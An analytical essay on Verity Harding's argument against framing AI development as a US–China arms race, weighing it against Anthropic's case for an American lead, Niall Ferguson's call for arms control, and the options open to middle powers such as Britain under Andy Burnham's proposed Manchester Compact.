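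Harding answers this pessimism by arguing that politics already influences how AI develops, so people can change its development by taking part in politics. She told TIME in 2023 that AI was too important to leave to "the AI community alone", according to Pembroke College, Oxford. Events in the United States, the country she most wanted to take the lead, have since gone against her. Donald Trump reversed his predecessor's executive order on AI risks as one of his first acts on returning to the presidency in 2025. Voters had elected him on a platform that promised to repeal the order, which is a problem for anyone who expects democratic control of AI to mean tighter control.

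## Is AI an arms race? Harding's case and the case against it

Donald Trump announced an AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with three executive orders to put it into effect, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The plan was titled *Winning the Race*. Harding objects to describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win, and her project at Cambridge exists largely to challenge that description.

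### The AI and Geopolitics Project

The AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) studies how the arms race story took hold and looks for areas where countries could work together. It also builds networks of people who want a broader approach and explains its findings to policymakers and the press, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*. The project openly aims to shift the debate towards cooperation, so its publications are best read as one side of an argument.

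Its first anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), came out on 29 June 2026. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, which Khalili calls *Reframing the AI Arms Race*, collects essays by academics, lawyers, politicians and diplomats. Alex Krook, who leads the project's policy and engagement work, edited it. The project had prepared a shorter version for a meeting at Jesus College, Cambridge, that January.

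According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues in one of the essays that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need does. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns from Japan's experience that middle powers, influential states below the rank of superpower, can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. His warning is slightly at odds with the rest, since a government that took it seriously might decide to compete harder.

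Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, offers aviation as a model. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says flying became safe because the industry tests and reviews every new tool, whereas AI companies treat safety as a hurdle. But airlines have a commercial reason to prevent crashes, because passengers avoid an airline they think unsafe, while an AI company can profit from a product that harms people who never bought it.

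### Harding's argument

Harding accepts that countries compete over AI. In The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, she said there was "some truth" in the arms race story. She told Khalili that competition is normal and healthy, and that countries can compete and cooperate at the same time.

Her objection is that leaders who believe they are in an arms race will create one. In her own essay, which Computer Weekly quotes, she writes that such leaders follow a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". A government that follows it has a reason to skip slow safety checks and keep useful research to itself. Its rival then has more reason to believe in the race and do the same.

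She also argues that there is no point at which one country will have won the AI race. People usually justify the risks of a race by the prize at the end. If there is no prize, a government that waits until it has won before taking precautions will never take them.

Harding gave Khalili two reasons why the idea spread. Some people sincerely believed AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands and that democracies should therefore control it. Others opposed regulation and found it useful to point to China as a threat. ChatGPT then appeared in November 2022, when the pandemic had made borders matter again and the war in Ukraine had made people think about weapons. She thinks the leading AI companies have helped spread the idea, because they gain power if the public thinks the technology is so new and dangerous that only they can manage it.

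She says the arms race idea means other countries must choose a superpower to follow. If the race continues, she expects governments to centralise control over AI and smaller states to become "vassal states". She wants middle powers to form a coalition instead, and suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring a huge population of users, for example, while the UK would bring researchers and start-ups and Canada would bring critical minerals. She also supports building up national capacity in Europe and the UK, but thinks it unrealistic for every country to make all its own AI, from chips to models.

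### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the sincere version of the argument that Harding describes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that dictatorships are currently limited because they need people to carry out their orders and cannot always count on them. AI could remove that limit. A government could use AI to read all electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with its policies and follow them with armed drones.

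Amodei also imagines AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military controlled such a system and nobody else had an equivalent, he doubts other countries could defend themselves. Nuclear weapons might not deter the attacker, because AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Defences such as drones that fight other drones would need AI about as capable as the attacker's.

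He concludes that democracies should not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. China is several years behind the US in making advanced chips in quantity, and he expects those years to be the critical ones. He would also restrict democracies, since he regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate, and he wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. His position on surveillance is close to Harding's.

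In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that a close contest would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing, and would make governments afraid to regulate. Amodei had similarly told ChinaTalk that nothing would hold either country back if the two stayed neck and neck. A large lead would give the leader time to be careful. Anthropic also doubted that Chinese developers were careful enough, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

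This is a better argument than the caricature of simply racing to finish first. Its weakness is that it depends on the leader choosing to spend the extra time on safety, and American companies also compete with each other. A company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals might be only slightly ahead of its closest American rival.

Harding's point about self-interest applies here too, because Anthropic would benefit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei lists AI companies, implicitly including his own, among the possible threats and asks for close scrutiny of them. Harding also advises companies, and would presumably agree that having a commercial interest in a view doesn't make it wrong.

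### The case for arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) shares Harding's fear of the rivalry but thinks the arms race is real. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between the superpowers. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, also expects AI to change what makes a country militarily powerful.

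Niall Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. One flaw it found, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Ferguson thinks China, which has no such model, has good reason to fear an American cyberattack. Its most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the advanced chips that American AI depends on.

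Amodei wants a lead in AI to protect democracies, but the same lead could provoke the conflict he fears. China cannot easily tell a defensive advantage from preparations for an attack, and Anthropic's talk of democracies "winning in 2028" is unlikely to reassure it.

Ferguson proposes détente, an easing of tension through negotiated limits. The companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The United States and China would agree on AI arms control and then stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. That might restrain the superpowers, but it would also leave countries such as Britain and India dependent on them, which Harding wants to avoid.

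### Does the language drive the policy?

Harding's critics show that governments could stop calling AI an arms race without changing their policies, or could keep the phrase and still negotiate. Anthropic wrote that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, which is almost exactly Harding's point, yet it still asked for tighter chip controls. Niall Ferguson accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons and still wants a treaty.

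The Trump administration's policies fit her theory better. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that state laws should not obstruct a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", and that Congress should not create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Ferguson recounts that Trump told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder, has argued that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

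All this shows people using the race as a reason not to regulate, but not that they would have regulated otherwise, and some of them plainly had other reasons to object. The rivalry is also older than the current talk. According to Anthropic, China started its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the United States restricted chip sales. In Harding's own history, two events, the release of ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine, first changed how people spoke. The new language may then have narrowed the choices that governments were willing to consider.

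People also disagree about what the label should describe. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", since AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. His point about military spending is fair, but it leaves out the companies, which Ferguson says may invest up to $9 trillion in five years. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"; Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race". This term drops the reference to arms but still describes a race, which suggests that it is hard to describe the situation without some idea of rivals trying to get ahead.

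Government records could eventually help settle the matter. They might show that fear of falling behind China led officials to drop a safety measure they had supported, or that the officials had never wanted the measure. Researchers could also compare governments that face similar competition but describe it differently. If their policies turned out alike, Harding's claim would look much weaker.

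### Could a small lead grow?

Harding's claim that there is no finish line depends on rivals being able to catch up. Amodei fears that they may not, because each generation of AI can help design the next. Anthropic explained that computing power adds to this effect. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, which make its models more useful for the next round of research. If this process is strong enough, the race could have something like a finish line, at the point where rivals can no longer catch the leader.

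Part of the process has already begun. Anthropic wrote in May that developers increasingly use AI to help build new models, and that it expected this to speed up progress. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

When progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a rival further behind. If the leader improves twice as fast as before, a rival six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress. But heavy use of AI does not prove that research has sped up, and a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. Chinese developers can use AI in their research too.

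They can also copy. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Yet in May it put the best Chinese models perhaps only several months behind the American ones. It attributed the small gap to smuggled chips, the use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So far, a very large advantage in chips has produced only a fairly short lead. Anthropic argues that governments could lengthen the lead by closing those routes.

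The next year or two should provide better evidence. Amodei's fear will look justified if the gap keeps growing while companies in both countries automate more of their research, and Harding's view will look justified if Chinese developers stay a few months behind despite tighter controls. Outsiders would also need to measure how much AI speeds up research at several companies, including Chinese ones, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep that data private.

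### The space race as a precedent

Harding wants policymakers to compare AI with the space race instead, as she did in her book. That was also a race, but she uses it to argue that rivals can set limits before anyone has won.

Her opponents disagree with her, and with each other, about when rivals are willing to negotiate. Niall Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China should want talks sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the United States has a large lead. In either situation, a Chinese government might do as the Soviet Union did and wait until it could negotiate as an equal.

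An AI agreement would be hard to check because governments cannot count copies of a computer program the way they can count missiles or watch rocket launches. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers on AI as capable as people in most areas, some experts argue that traditional arms control suits such systems badly. Large data centres are easier to find than programs because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments would learn more from a limited trial, in which American and Chinese inspectors checked how the other side was using one such centre, than from further debate about the 1960s.

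### What middle powers can do

Diane Coyle, another contributor to the anthology, argues that the arms race metaphor harms middle powers by making their national interest seem a matter of choosing a side, according to Computer Weekly. But these countries depend on American technology whatever metaphor they use. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Shortly before Khalili interviewed Harding, the Trump administration had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market, and other countries had no say in the decision.

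Some smaller countries do control things that the superpowers need. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Anthropic also credits firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with essential parts of the supply chain. Harding suggested neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan for her coalition. That is odd, because their companies probably have more power to disrupt AI development than Canada's mines do. Using that power would be risky, especially for Taiwan, which depends on American protection.

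Middle powers have so far tended to join American schemes. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. France at first opposed the EU's participation, and the EU joined only in late June 2026. Brookings called alignment with Washington the default where middle powers have not built their own framework. Harding could take that as support for her proposal, but several of her proposed members have already made commitments elsewhere.

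Think tanks have suggested different responses. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argued for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country develops and uses AI in its national interest. In March, Chatham House (2026), a London institute for international affairs, took a more pessimistic view, arguing that the politics and economics of AI make global coordination close to impossible and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, favoured looser groups. He quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on building coalitions issue by issue, which would require less of each member than a standing alliance.

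By October Chatham House saw more opportunity for cooperation. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found that middle powers increasingly recognised the need to work together and urged Britain to help. Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute. Other governments took an interest after it evaluated Mythos in April, ARY News reported. But the minister responsible, Liz Kendall, said that working with other middle powers should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, a reassurance that limits how hard Britain can bargain.

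The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since tried a broader approach. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, making developers disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts check their work, and directing AI towards public benefit (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which is close to what Harding argues in her book.

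Harding wants middle powers to combine so that the superpowers have to listen, whereas Burnham is asking the superpowers to join his Compact from the start. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that he needs both the United States and China on board. The urgency may help him, because a danger to every country gives rivals some reason to agree. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

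If several middle powers together won a concession that one of them had failed to win alone, that would be good evidence of leverage. The concession might be guaranteed access to American models, or the right to test a model before its release. American and Chinese signatures on the Compact would be weaker evidence if it required nothing new of them.
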